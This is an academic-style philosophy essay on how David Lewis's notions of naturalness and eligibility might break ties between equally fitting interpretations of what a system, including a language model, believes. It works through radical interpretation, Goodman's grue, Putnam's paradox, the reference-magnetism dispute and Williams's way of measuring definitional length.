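# Naturalness and eligibility as tie-breakers between interpretations of AI systems

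## How can two interpretations of a system fit equally well?

People explain one another's behavior by belief and desire. Karl carries an umbrella because he thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Many people now explain AI systems the same way, saying that a chatbot answered "Paris" because it knows the capital of France. Philosophers use the word "interpretation" for an assignment of beliefs and desires to a whole system, along with meanings for its words or inner states. Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of it assigns. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on the welfare of AI agents, credits the view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, for whom having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that those beliefs and desires would make rational.

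That definition relies on there being a best interpretation, but two incompatible interpretations may do equally well, and then the view gives no single answer. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1983 that such ties be broken in favor of the interpretation with the more natural contents, where a natural property is one whose instances really resemble one another. The reason for wanting such a rule depends on how ties arise.

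### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows nothing about Karl's mind or language but knows every physical fact about him: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, which particles make him up, his whole history, and what causes what. From these facts, the interpreter has to "solve for the rest", which means finding Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in both the interpreter's language and Karl's, and the meanings of Karl's sentences and words.

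The all-knowing interpreter is only a device. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine what Karl thinks, not how anyone could find it out. He assumed that two Karls who were physically exactly alike could not differ in mind, so if the physical facts leave open what Karl thinks, no further fact settles it.

To connect the physical facts to the mental ones, Lewis listed six principles drawn from common sense about persons. Four of them mainly concern language. One, for instance, requires that the rules giving Karl's sentences their meanings be finite and preferably simple. The other two govern belief and desire directly. One of these, Rationalization, requires that Karl's attitudes give him good reasons for what he does. His action should have the highest expected utility of those available to him, where expected utility is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each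 weighted by how probable Karl takes it to be.

Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, given his life. In the version Lewis preferred, a shared method of learning should lead from the interpreter's evidence to roughly the interpreter's beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly Karl's. If Karl grew up with false maps, the interpreter should assign him false beliefs about geography. A cruder version would assign him the interpreter's own opinions.

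In later work Lewis reorganised these principles around fit, or how well an interpretation agrees with the facts that constrain it. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis's theory, reconstructs the simplest version. Let P be a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, and U a function that gives each of them a value. Write P(·|e) for the probabilities after learning e. The pair of P and U fits Karl if every course of evidence e that he might receive would put him in a state that causes behaviour which P(·|e) and U rank at least as high as any alternative.

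Dispositions count even if nothing ever triggers them. As Elliott points out, Karl may fear clowns all his life and never meet one, and his disposition to run from red noses is still part of that fear. Facts about others of Karl's kind count too. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compared Karl with a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain hardware state amounts to having a certain number in register 17 because of what that state generally does in calculators of that model, even in a defective machine where it does something else.

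Davidson named the project in 1973. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025), Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas Lewis's may look inside. On Lewis's account, Davidson's problem is to work out Karl's beliefs and meanings together from the sentences he holds true. But the interpreter can offset a change in the meanings by changing the beliefs, and vice versa. Karl may assent to a sentence because it means that snow is white and he believes that, or because it means something else that he also believes. Lewis suspected that Davidson's problem, taken alone, might leave much undetermined even if the full problem does not.

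### From Karl to a neural network

Chalmers adds a version for machines, called computational interpretation, which starts from the computational facts about a system and relevant facts about its environment, and works out the system's attitudes from them. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, its weights (the numbers fixed by training), its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input), its inputs and outputs, and its history. Lewis's interpreter was a fiction because nobody has that kind of information about a brain, but researchers can come close to having it for an AI system. They can read its weights and activations, and they can run it under new conditions. Fewer ties between interpretations should therefore come from missing data, and the ties that remain are harder to dismiss.

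Many philosophers would say the problem doesn't arise, because AI systems have no beliefs to interpret. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs lack literal meaning because the model cannot have the intentions that literal meaning requires. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) critically examines two common arguments against language models having minds, and is more favorable to modest claims about what they believe.

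Chalmers avoids this dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by describing the systems people chat with as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his definition, a system quasi-believes that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers's term doesn't commit him to that. He admits that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs; a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that it takes too little, since ELIZA, a very basic chatbot of the 1960s, would also qualify, and that a single prompt telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs.

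Those are fair complaints about how much the term explains. They do not touch the problem of ties, and neither does the term. The definition mentions "an appropriate interpretation scheme". If two appropriate schemes disagree, the system quasi-believes that p on one of them and not on the other. One can read every "believes" below as "quasi-believes" where a model is concerned, and the difficulty is exactly the same size. (Quasi-belief depends on behaviour alone, whereas computational interpretation also draws on inner workings. The second therefore has more resources for breaking ties.)

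### Three ways to get a tie

Beliefs and desires can trade off against each other. Suppose Karl takes his umbrella. On one interpretation, he thinks the chance of rain is 1/2, values having the umbrella in rain at +4, and values carrying it on a dry day at −2. The expected gain from taking it is ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1. On another, he thinks the chance of rain is only 1/5, but values having the umbrella in rain at +10 and carrying it on a dry day at −1.25. The expected gain is ⅕ × 10 − ⅘ × 1.25 = 1, so both interpretations predict that he takes it.

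Now suppose Karl hears a forecast that is three times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. On the first interpretation, the chance of rain drops to 1/4 and the expected gain from taking the umbrella to −0.5. On the second, the chance drops to 1/13 and the gain to about −0.4. Karl leaves the umbrella at home on both. His choice depends on probability multiplied by value, and the two interpretations start with the same products, which any forecast changes in the same proportions. The interpretations agree on all Karl's choices if the second multiplies whatever is at stake in rain by 2.5 and whatever is at stake on dry days by 0.625. No test of what Karl would do could then tell us which interpretation is right.

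Charity can. If Karl lives in a town where it rains every other day, and has noticed, he ought to think the chance is about 1/2. This is the division of labour that Elliott finds in Lewis's later papers, *New Work for a Theory of Universals* among them: fit comes first, Lewis expected it to leave the choice of contents badly open, and principles about what a person could reasonably believe and want then choose among the interpretations that fit. (Lewis by then called these principles of humanity. They overlap with his earlier charity without quite matching it.)

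We can reinterpret a language by permuting the objects its words refer to. Suppose a world contains only Paris, Lyon and France, and a language has a name for each object, the predicate "is a city" and the relation "is the capital of". One permutation maps Paris to Lyon, Lyon to France, and France to Paris. A permuted interpretation applies this mapping to whatever each expression originally referred to, so the name "Paris" now refers to Lyon, and the predicate and relation change in the same way.

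| Expression | Standard interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Lyon |
| "Lyon" | Lyon | France |
| "France" | France | Paris |
| "is a city" | true of Paris and Lyon | true of Lyon and France |
| "is the capital of" | holds of Paris and France, in that order | holds of Lyon and Paris, in that order |

"Paris is the capital of France" is true on both the standard and the permuted interpretation. On the permuted one, it is about Lyon and Paris, and the permuted relation holds of that pair. "Lyon is the capital of France" is false on both. On the permuted one, it is about France and Paris, and the permuted relation does not hold of that pair. "France is a city" is also false on both. "Something is not a city" is true on both, because of France on the standard interpretation and Paris on the permuted one.

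The same is true of every sentence of the language. A name's new object is in a predicate's new range exactly when its old object was in the old range. The truth value of a sentence built with words like "not" and "and" depends only on the truth values of its parts. "Every" and "some" still cover the same three objects, because the swap leaves none out.

The permuted interpretation agrees with the standard one on truth conditions as well as truth values. Suppose France had made Lyon its capital. The standard relation would then hold of Lyon and France, and the permuted relation, following the swap, would hold of France and Paris. "Paris is the capital of France" would be false on both interpretations. But the permuted predicates have more convoluted meanings. On the permuted interpretation, a thing "is a city" if it is Lyon and Paris is a city, or it is France and Lyon is a city, or it is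 Paris and France is a city.

Lewis, citing examples from W. V. Quine, thought it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave the meanings of words open unless some further constraint applies. How much this matters for belief depends on what a belief's content is. If the content is just the set of possible situations in which the belief is true, the permutation does not change it. If the content is built from concepts, which Chalmers describes as one standard view, then a thought about Paris differs from a thought about Lyon, and the two equally good interpretations disagree about what the system believes.

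A natural reply is that people say "Paris" because of Paris, not Lyon. Several of the theories of content that Chalmers surveys would allow for this. Informational theories, for instance, hold that an inner state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. An interpreter who adds a requirement of that kind has a reason to reject the permuted interpretation. The permutation argument shows that sentence-level truth conditions alone do not single out one interpretation, and it leaves open what should be added to them.

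Two predicates can also agree on every case examined so far and differ on later ones. The standard example is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after 2049.

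Goodman answered the objection that "grue" has a date in its definition by introducing "bleen", which means blue if examined before 2050 and green if not. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to use a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen if not. Which word needs a date therefore depends on which words one starts with, so the definitions alone don't set "green" apart from "grue".

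Grue is a particular problem for charity. Karl has seen many green emeralds, so he ought to expect the next one to be green. This assumes that a reasonable person projects green, not grue, from past cases to new ones, which evidence and consistency alone do not establish. Lewis made this assumption, and Elliott lists a presumption against expecting unexamined emeralds to be grue among the constraints Lewis placed on interpretation.

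### What does the model believe about Paris?

Consider a language model that answers questions and whose weights no longer change. Someone asks it for the capital of France and it outputs "Paris". (Chalmers uses the same fact as his example of a belief that a person keeps even when asleep.) Here are three candidates for what the model believes:

- **The world reading:** Paris is the capital of France.
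- **The text reading:** people write that Paris is the capital of France.
- **The 2050 reading:** Paris is the capital of France until the end of 2049, and Lyon is from then on.

The text reading has serious support. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns against using words like "knows" and "believes" loosely about these systems, and explains a model's answer by which words are likely to come next, given the public body of text. Chalmers finds it "tricky" to say whether a model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, but he leans towards including the world, partly because the model works in a language whose words already have meanings.

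If the only evidence is the answer "Paris" to the ordinary question, the three readings fit equally well. This tie mostly reflects a lack of testing, since the facts that would separate the readings already exist. A researcher can test the 2050 reading by telling the model that the year is 2060 and asking again. If the model still answers "Paris", that counts against the reading. To test the text reading, the researcher can ask about a subject on which most writers repeat a mistake but the model has seen good grounds for the correct answer. A model that answers correctly is not just reporting what people mostly write.

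Both readings can be patched. The 2050 reading passes its test if the interpreter adds that the model uses "Paris" to mean Lyon in sentences about 2050 and later. The patched reading then matches every output the model could give. It also matches the model's inner workings, if an interpreter may assign one inner state different contents depending on the date under discussion. The model's evidence can also be read as supporting a move to Lyon, because it consists of sentences, and many of them place the later capital in Lyon if the interpreter reads "Paris" the same way there. The two readings might therefore fit all the facts equally well, but treating them as tied is absurd, and we need to explain why.

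The text reading is more worrying because it is not absurd. It can be patched by replacing "people write" with "writers whom the model treats as reliable would write", and by giving the model a desire to repeat such writers where the world reading gives it a desire to state the truth. The change in desire makes up for the change in belief, as it did with the umbrella. Looking inside the model may not help much, because it learns about France only through text, so an inner state that carries information about the capital also carries information about the text. If France had moved its government while everyone kept writing "Paris", the model would still have answered "Paris", but so would a schoolchild who has only read about France, and nobody concludes from this that the child's belief is about books. Goldstein and Levinstein address the general worry that a system fed only on strings of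 text cannot understand the world outside them, which is one of three sceptical challenges they set out to refute. It remains open whether the patched text reading ties with the world reading on all the facts, or only on those that anyone has thought to check so far. Researchers have demonstrated related ties in real networks.

What a tie-breaker could do depends on the kind of tie. An engineer who has not run the 2060 test may still favor the world reading because it is more natural. Naturalness is then an evidential tie-breaker, meaning that it helps the engineer guess which content the model has. This requires some reason to think that training tends to produce natural contents, and a later test can overturn the guess.

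If two interpretations fit all the facts equally well, no further test can decide between them. Lewis assumes that these facts fix the mental facts, so there is also no hidden truth about which interpretation is correct. One may then accept that what the system believes is indeterminate where the interpretations differ. Lewis allowed for this in 1983, and suggested crediting Karl either with only what the tied interpretations agree on or, more daringly, with everything that any of them assigns. For the Paris model, the cautious option leaves very little, since the world reading and the text reading disagree even on whether the belief is about a city.

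The alternative is a constitutive tie-breaker, one that is part of what makes a content the right one. Lewis committed himself to looking for such tie-breakers in 1974, when he wrote that anyone who showed him two perfect solutions that differed over belief would have "proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". Defending a constitutive tie-breaker, unlike the engineer's, requires arguing that favouring some contents over others is part of what it is to have a belief at all. A record of successful predictions about what models believe would not help, because when two interpretations tie on all the facts, there is nothing to check the predictions against.

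## What role did Lewis give to naturalness?

Lewis used naturalness to explain how words get their referents and how inner states, such as beliefs, get their contents. His account of inner states bears most directly on what a model believes, but his account of words is better known, and many readers have taken it for his whole theory. Both accounts grew out of a reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

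### How to make a false theory true

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, begins with a detective who says that "Jack the Ripper" did various things. The detective doesn't know who the murderer is, but the name refers to whoever did those things, if anyone did. Words that already have referents fix the referent of the new name. Global descriptivism applies this method to the whole vocabulary at once, so our words refer to whatever would make our total theory of the world true.

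The trouble is that something nearly always would. Take a theory of four sentences, built around a planet that some nineteenth-century astronomers wrongly placed inside Mercury's orbit:

- Vulcan is a planet.
- Mercury is a planet.
- Vulcan is closer to the Sun than Mercury.
- No planet is closer to the Sun than Vulcan.

Now let "Vulcan" refer to a teapot and "Mercury" to a sparrow. Let "is a planet" apply only to those two things, and let "is closer to the Sun than" hold only of the teapot and the sparrow, in that order. All four sentences are then true.

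The trick works for any consistent theory, because some possible arrangement of objects makes the theory true. If the real world contains at least as many things as that arrangement, an interpreter can pair each object in the arrangement with a real thing and interpret the theory's names and predicates to match. Reshuffling Paris, Lyon and France left every sentence's truth conditions unchanged, but here the interpreter chooses referents to turn false sentences into true ones.

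Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory, as well supported as any theory could be, might still be false. Lewis thought this conclusion incredible. He reasoned that an ideal theory could be false, so making our theory true cannot be the only constraint on reference. Lewis warned that he was paraphrasing Putnam freely. In *Putnam's Paradox*, a later paper with the same main title as Lewis's, van Fraassen (1997) finds several arguments in Putnam's text and says Lewis isolated one of them.

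Putnam replied that any further constraint on interpretation is just more theory. Suppose someone proposes that a name refers only to what causes people to use it. That would rule out a teapot as the referent of "Vulcan", because no teapot caused astronomers to write the name. But Putnam would add the proposal to the total theory, where its words need interpreting like the rest. If "causes" is interpreted so that it holds between the teapot and the astronomers' uses of "Vulcan", the enlarged theory also comes true.

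Lewis replied that an interpretation can make the description of a constraint true without obeying the constraint. The teapot interpretation makes the sentence about causes true by changing what "causes" means. But it still assigns "Vulcan" a thing that never caused anyone to use the name, so a real causal constraint would rule the interpretation out. Lewis admitted that someone who gives this reply may be right and still not win the debate, because a sceptic can always ask what gives the words of the latest answer their reference, and the respondent can only offer more words.

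Lewis also thought that Putnam's answer got its appeal from a deeper assumption, that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". If speakers had to stipulate every constraint, they would do so by saying or thinking something, and an interpreter could reinterpret that too. So the constraint has to hold without anyone having stipulated it.

### Eligible referents

A causal constraint could meet that condition. But Lewis saw causal connections as part of the description that speakers associate with a word, which makes them part of the theory again. He instead adopted G. H. Merrill's suggestion to place the constraint on the referents. Most classes of things are miscellaneous, such as a class containing only a teapot and a sparrow. A few have boundaries that follow real sameness and difference, and these are eligible to be a word's referent.

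Merrill made eligibility all-or-nothing, but Lewis made it a matter of degree. The class of silver things does better than the class of metal things, green things do worse, and grue things worse still. All of these do far better than an utterly random class. The properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, come top, and other properties rank lower the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to physics. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between eligible referents and a true total theory. That is why people had words for cats long before they had words for the properties of quarks. (How to measure the chains, and whether eligibility can outweigh the way people use a word, are separate problems.)

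Particular objects differ in eligibility too. In *New Work*, Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemical make-up of matter change abruptly at Bruce's boundary, but not at the chunk's.

Eligibility rules out the teapot. It does not by itself make the four sentences false, because an interpreter can let "Vulcan" refer to Mercury and "Mercury" to Venus. Both are planets, so they are highly eligible, and all four sentences come out true. The other things astronomers said about Mercury, such as how long it takes to orbit the Sun, count against this interpretation. Lewis therefore claimed only that, with eligibility in place, nothing *guarantees* that a theory will come true. The larger the theory, the harder it is to find eligible referents that make its mistaken claims true.

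### Perverse beliefs with desires to match

Lewis conceded that Putnam's way of setting up the problem left out conversation and, worse, thought. He therefore set language aside and asked how inner states with certain causes and effects get their contents. The requirement of fit, stated earlier for a probability distribution P and a value function U, helps determine those contents, but Lewis argued that it cannot fully determine them.

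Call two possible worlds equivalent if Karl has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. They can differ in anything he never observes. The value that Karl places on an action b after evidence e is an average of U over the worlds where he has that evidence and acts in that way, weighted by P:

value of b after e = Σ P(w)U(w) / Σ P(w), summing over every world w in which e and b both hold.

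If a world belongs in these sums, so does every world equivalent to it. An interpreter can therefore swap the values of P and U between two equivalent worlds without changing either sum. Karl's possible actions then have the same ranking as before, whatever evidence he might receive, so the new interpretation fits as well as the old one.

Suppose Karl can give money to a distant famine fund and will never hear what happened to the money. The probabilities below cover both his choice and its results, as this form of decision theory requires.

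| World | Sensible P | Sensible U | Perverse P | Perverse U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl gives, and the money feeds people | 0.45 | +10 | 0.05 | −10 |
| Karl gives, and the money poisons people | 0.05 | −10 | 0.45 | +10 |
| Karl keeps the money | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

On the sensible interpretation, the value of giving the money is (0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 10) / 0.5 = 8, and the value of keeping it is 0. The perverse interpretation gives the same figures, but on that interpretation Karl thinks the money is nine times more likely to poison people than to feed them, and he gives it because he hopes it will poison them.

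Lewis's argument is more alarming than the umbrella example, where both interpretations of Karl were sane, because it turns any sane interpretation into mad ones. It also applies to induction. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson pairs each world where all emeralds are green with the nearest one where all are grue, assuming that the emeralds that differ are ones Karl and the people he talks to could never come across. Swapping the paired worlds gives an interpretation on which Karl is exactly as confident that all emeralds are grue as he originally was that they are all green. What he does, and what he would do after other evidence, fits both interpretations equally well.

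Lewis called his simplifications "dire". They leave out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of Karl's logical ability, among other things. He proved that an account of the idealised agent leaves room for perverse interpretations, but he only conjectured that a realistic account would leave the same room.

### What a reasonable person could think

Lewis used charity to exclude the perverse interpretations, treating it as a presumption that other considerations can defeat. For Lewis, being reasonable partly means having attitudes whose contents are not too unnatural. This applies to desires as well as to beliefs about emeralds. For example, we presume that Karl wants a long life, rather than a long life unless he was born on a Monday and, in that case, a life lasting an even number of weeks.

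Naturalness is only part of what rules out perverse interpretations. In the famine example, poisoning people is no more gerrymandered a property than feeding them. To reject the perverse Karl, we also need presumptions about what people can want for its own sake and about what his experience makes probable. Lewis's stock example of an unintelligible basic desire was a craving for a saucer of mud. Schwarz (2006) points out in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* that a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup.

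Naturalness matters more in a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. A student doing sums intends to add whenever a plus sign appears. Quaddition (the operation philosophers usually write as "quus") gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever either number exceeds a certain bound. The puzzle is what makes it true that a student who has never met numbers that large intends to add rather than quadd. An interpreter can read anything the student has said, and anything written in the student's brain, as an instruction to quadd. Asking what the student would do with larger numbers may not help, since the student might just give up and complain that the homework was too hard.

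Lewis defended the naive answer that the student intends to add because adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big. Quadding would be doing something different, and nothing in the student amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. This answer works only if cases of adding really are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. Addition is not perfectly natural, but quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so addition is the default interpretation. Someone could still intend to quadd, but they would have to say or think something that fitted badly with an intention to add.

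Lewis held that naturalness is objective and is part of what it takes for a property to feature in a thought, which makes it a constitutive tie-breaker. He rejected the idea that properties become natural because people take an interest in them. Nor did he offer the presumption that people mostly think in natural terms as a discovery about psychology. To discover this, someone would first have to work out what people think, and without the presumption too many interpretations fit for anyone to do that. The engineer's guess that training tends to produce natural contents is a different kind of claim, and Lewis's argument does not support it.

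The argument also assumes that meanings or contents are fairly determinate, which is easier to grant for people than for machines. Lewis took it as a plain fact that our words have fairly determinate meanings. He was more certain of this than of any philosophical argument against it, and he looked for what must be true to explain it. No one is justified in being as confident that a language model's inner states have determinate contents. Someone who doubts that they do can accept everything Lewis proved about fit and conclude that the model's beliefs are indeterminate.

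### Did Lewis believe in reference magnets?

A reference magnet is a thing or property that a word or thought is about because it is more natural than rivals that fit equally well. On the usual reading, Lewis held that a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on intentionality*, treats Lewis's reply to Putnam as his most detailed answer to the question of how mental states come to be about things.

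If the magnetism that helps fix what words mean were also the whole explanation of belief, a believer would need inner words for it to act on. Lewis left open whether people have a language of thought, which is a system of inner sentences with word-like parts. If a neural network's inner states do not divide neatly into such parts, magnetism could rank interpretations of the words the network produces, but not interpretations of its beliefs.

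In *Against magnetism*, Schwarz (2014) finds no evidence that Lewis ever held the view. Elsewhere Lewis explained language by convention. People try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect the same of each other. These conventions give truth conditions to whole sentences, and they rest on what people believe and intend. Naturalness therefore affects language only through its effect on thought, except in the case of sentences too long for anyone to use.

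In the 2006 draft of his case, Schwarz adds that global descriptivism is too poor a theory for Lewis to have believed, with or without magnets. It cannot handle a language whose only sentences are "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining", since none of them helps to define the others. Magnets would also create secret meanings. If someone introduced "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration, the word might mean only a member of the Bush administration, because that class is more natural, and nobody would know. It was also in character for Lewis to strengthen a theory he rejected, since he once attacked one of his own theories under his cat's name.

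The best support for this reading comes from Lewis himself, who wrote in 1984 that it would be better "to start with the attitudes and go on to language". He discussed words first only because Putnam had. If Schwarz is right, Lewis's theory suits a system without a settled language of thought rather well, because it assigns content to the total inner state, however that state divides. But naturalness then plays only a small role. Schwarz suspects that perception, together with ordinary expectations about what people want and believe, would rule out most deviant interpretations anyway. This is less plausible for a language model, which takes in the world as text and may not want what people want.

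Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride defend the usual reading, drawing partly on Lewis's letters. In a 2001 letter, which Schwarz discusses in the 2019 reply *Lewis on magnetism*, Lewis wrote that fairly determinate content "requires reference magnetism". On Janssen-Lauret and MacBride's account, conventions settle the truth conditions of sentences, and naturalness then selects the referents of words from the assignments that deliver those truth conditions. The permuted interpretation of "Paris" left this choice open. Since the permuted predicates are more gerrymandered, "Paris" refers to Paris and not to Lyon.

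Schwarz accepts that the view is coherent but denies that it is the theory of the 1984 paper, which was supposed to explain how whole sentences could be false. He imagines a community whose only mistake is to accept "all birds breathe fire". If referents are chosen to be natural and to make sentences true, "breathe fire" might refer to breathing with air sacs, a fairly natural property that only birds have. The sentence would then be true, although by convention it is true only if all birds breathe fire. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride answered in the comments that a referent must first respect the conventional truth conditions, which rules out the air-sac property. This answer works, but it means that naturalness only breaks ties that convention leaves.

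The letters do not settle the matter, because Lewis could have written of magnetism while thinking of its indirect effect through belief. The strongest evidence Schwarz knows of against his own reading is a 1993 footnote in which Lewis says that the more eligible candidate wins by default, and seems to mean referents of words as well as objects of thought. Schwarz is 80 to 90 per cent confident in his reading, and about 99 per cent confident that Lewis did not endorse the theory he defended against Putnam. The dispute matters less to the question of what a model believes than its intensity suggests, because Janssen-Lauret and MacBride agree that Lewis needed naturalness to fix the contents of thoughts before it could fix the referents of words.

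### Between the two readings

Weatherson once held the usual reading but now accepts most of Schwarz's case, and he explains why the usual reading so often gives the right answer. Seeing green emeralds does not make it reasonable to believe that all emeralds are grue, so we could interpret "green" as meaning grue only by giving the speaker an unreasonable belief. Naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, which affects what we should take the speaker to believe, and that in turn affects what the speaker's words mean. Weatherson considers "use plus naturalness" a handy shortcut when we understand most of a language and are unsure of one word, but he thinks it fails as a general theory.

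He argues that it fails against an interpretation on which everyday sentences describe some mathematical structure. O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, and Daniels walks to the fridge. The walk would make no sense if the sentence were about mathematics. This defence depends on people doing things besides talking, so an interpreter of an AI agent that orders goods or runs programs can use it too. An interpreter of a model that only produces text has far less to go on.

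Weatherson also argues that Lewis used one notion of naturalness for two purposes. A property may be natural in the sense that it makes things objectively alike and figures in the laws of nature, or in the sense that it is reasonable to generalise from it. We generalise easily about colours, which matter little to physics. Being an electron matters a great deal to physics, but we could not reasonably generalise about electrons unless we knew that it did. In Weatherson's view, only the second kind affects belief, and it may even depend on how human beings in fact generalise. Someone interpreting a neural network would then have to work out what the network could reasonably infer from its training, and could not do so from a list of fundamental physical properties.

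Elliott regards naturalness as mostly a distraction from Lewis's theory. Anandi Hattiangadi had described the theory as a vote in which one voter cares about Karl's evidence, another about his behaviour and a third about naturalness, and the best compromise wins. Elliott objects that these voters would ignore most of what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different. That is central to fit, which came first for Lewis. Lewis also didn't try to make Karl as rational as possible. We ordinarily take people to be somewhat rational, and an interpretation that made Karl flawless would be a bad one.

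Elliott compares contents, as Lewis understands them, to temperatures. We label states of heat with numbers because relations among the numbers mirror relations among the states, not because the numbers are inside the things we measure. In the same way, contents label inner states by their place in a network of causes and effects. To interpret a language model, it would be enough to find states with the right causes and effects, and a way of labelling them that would also correctly label the states that further evidence would produce. The interpreter would not have to find a sentence about Paris written in the model's weights.

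The labels come from common-sense psychology, however, which describes what is typical of humans. Elliott thinks Lewis would have allowed for Martians with basic desires unlike ours. Lewis only sketched the principles of fit and wrote even less about what makes a belief or desire reasonable. Anyone who applies his theory to a model must therefore first decide what is reasonable for something that learned about the world from text.

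## How is the naturalness of an interpretation measured, and does the measure pick the right one?

Lewis ranked properties by the chains of definitions that connect them to physics. He left open how to measure a chain, and how to turn a ranking of single properties into a ranking of whole interpretations. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams (2011) reconstructs both steps for the meanings of words. Someone interpreting a neural network could make the same calculation for its inner states, if those states divide into parts that each have content.

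### Adding up definitions

The calculation starts with a canonical language, in which every definition must be written. The language has a small logical vocabulary ("and", "not", "every", identity, variables and brackets, and perhaps a word for overlap between objects) and predicates for perfectly natural properties. Lewis takes these properties from fundamental physics, so the language has no word for cats or cities.

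A formula of this language defines a property if, necessarily, it is true of exactly the things that have the property. Since any definition can be padded, only the shortest one counts, and Williams suggests measuring its length by the number of connectives, words like "and" and "not". If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each scores 0, and the property of having both scores 1. A lower score means a more natural property. As an example of a longer definition, Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, borrows Ted Sider's simplified account of a hydrogen atom: there is an electron and there is a proton, and the first orbits the second. That takes two connectives, but a full version would also have to describe the proton in terms of quarks. A definition of wood would have to describe all the atoms and molecules in it.

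The interpreter then adds up the scores of the contents assigned to all the words in the vocabulary, and a lower total makes the interpretation more eligible. Finally, the interpreter weighs eligibility against fit. Williams doesn't specify their relative weight here, so we don't know how many connectives are as bad as one platitude that comes out false. When two interpretations fit equally well, the relative weight doesn't matter, because the one with the lower total wins as long as eligibility counts for anything.

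Small decisions about which logical connectives to allow affect the naturalness ranking. "A or B" takes one connective if the language contains "or". If the language contains only "and" and "not", the shortest equivalent is "not (not A and not B)", which takes four. A conjunction of four basic properties takes three in both languages, so it is less natural than the disjunction in the first language and more natural in the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, the choice of permitted constructions may make a significant difference to the ranking.

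Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, think other ways of counting would be just as much in Lewis's spirit. One could give "or" more weight than "and". One could also count the states of the smallest Turing machine (an idealised computer) that writes out the definition, which would favour long definitions with a regular pattern. But they warn against allowing names in the language. If it has the word "instantiates" and a name for every property, grue can be defined as "instantiates grueness", which is as short as the matching definition of green.

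### The same simplicity as in the laws of nature

To explain why the length of a definition in physics should have anything to do with what a word means, Williams says that Lewis already needed this measure for his theory of the laws of nature.

Lewis held that the laws of nature are the generalisations that follow from the best overall theory of the world, the one that best combines simplicity with information. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, shows why simplicity has to count. We could add to the final theory of physics a law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so neither this law nor its opposite would conflict with anything that happens. The expanded theory would fit the facts as well as the original, and would be worse only because it is less simple.

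But simplicity depends on vocabulary. Let "F" be a predicate that applies to a thing if and only if the whole of physics is true. "Something is F" then states all of physics in three words. Lewis blocked this by comparing theories only after rewriting them in the canonical language, whose predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, so "F" must be replaced by everything it abbreviates.

An interpretation is also a theory, with a clause for each word, such as "'is an atom' applies to a thing if and only if it is an atom". To measure its simplicity, we rewrite the right-hand side of each clause in the canonical language. Suppose the vocabulary has N words, the definition for word i has length dᵢ, and the rest of each clause has a fixed length k. Then

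complexity of the interpretation = Nk + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N).

Rival interpretations of the same vocabulary share the term Nk, so the difference in their complexity equals the difference in the total length of their definitions. On this account, the more eligible interpretation is therefore the simpler theory. Rules for combining words into sentences also add complexity, but Williams sets these aside where the rivals agree on them.

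This makes eligibility look less like a device for getting rid of awkward examples. In 1975 Lewis said that the parts of a sentence mean what the best grammar assigns to them, but worried that "best" was no more objective than our ways of evaluating grammars. As Williams reads him, Lewis kept that theory and later added an objective account of simplicity. This also explains why linguists are right to prefer simple theories of what speakers mean, since simplicity is part of what makes such a theory correct. Paul Boghossian pointed out to Williams that this reassures someone who studies speakers from outside more than it reassures a speaker who wonders what his own words mean. People who interpret language models are also studying them from outside.

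Still, any problem with this account of simplicity is also a problem for eligibility. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, asks whether general relativity is simpler than the straightforward equations of population ecology just because the ecologist's terms take longer to define in the terms of physics. He answers that nobody has to choose between a theory of biology and a theory of physics. Rival theories within biology use terms whose definitions are about equally long, so the shared length cancels out when we compare them.

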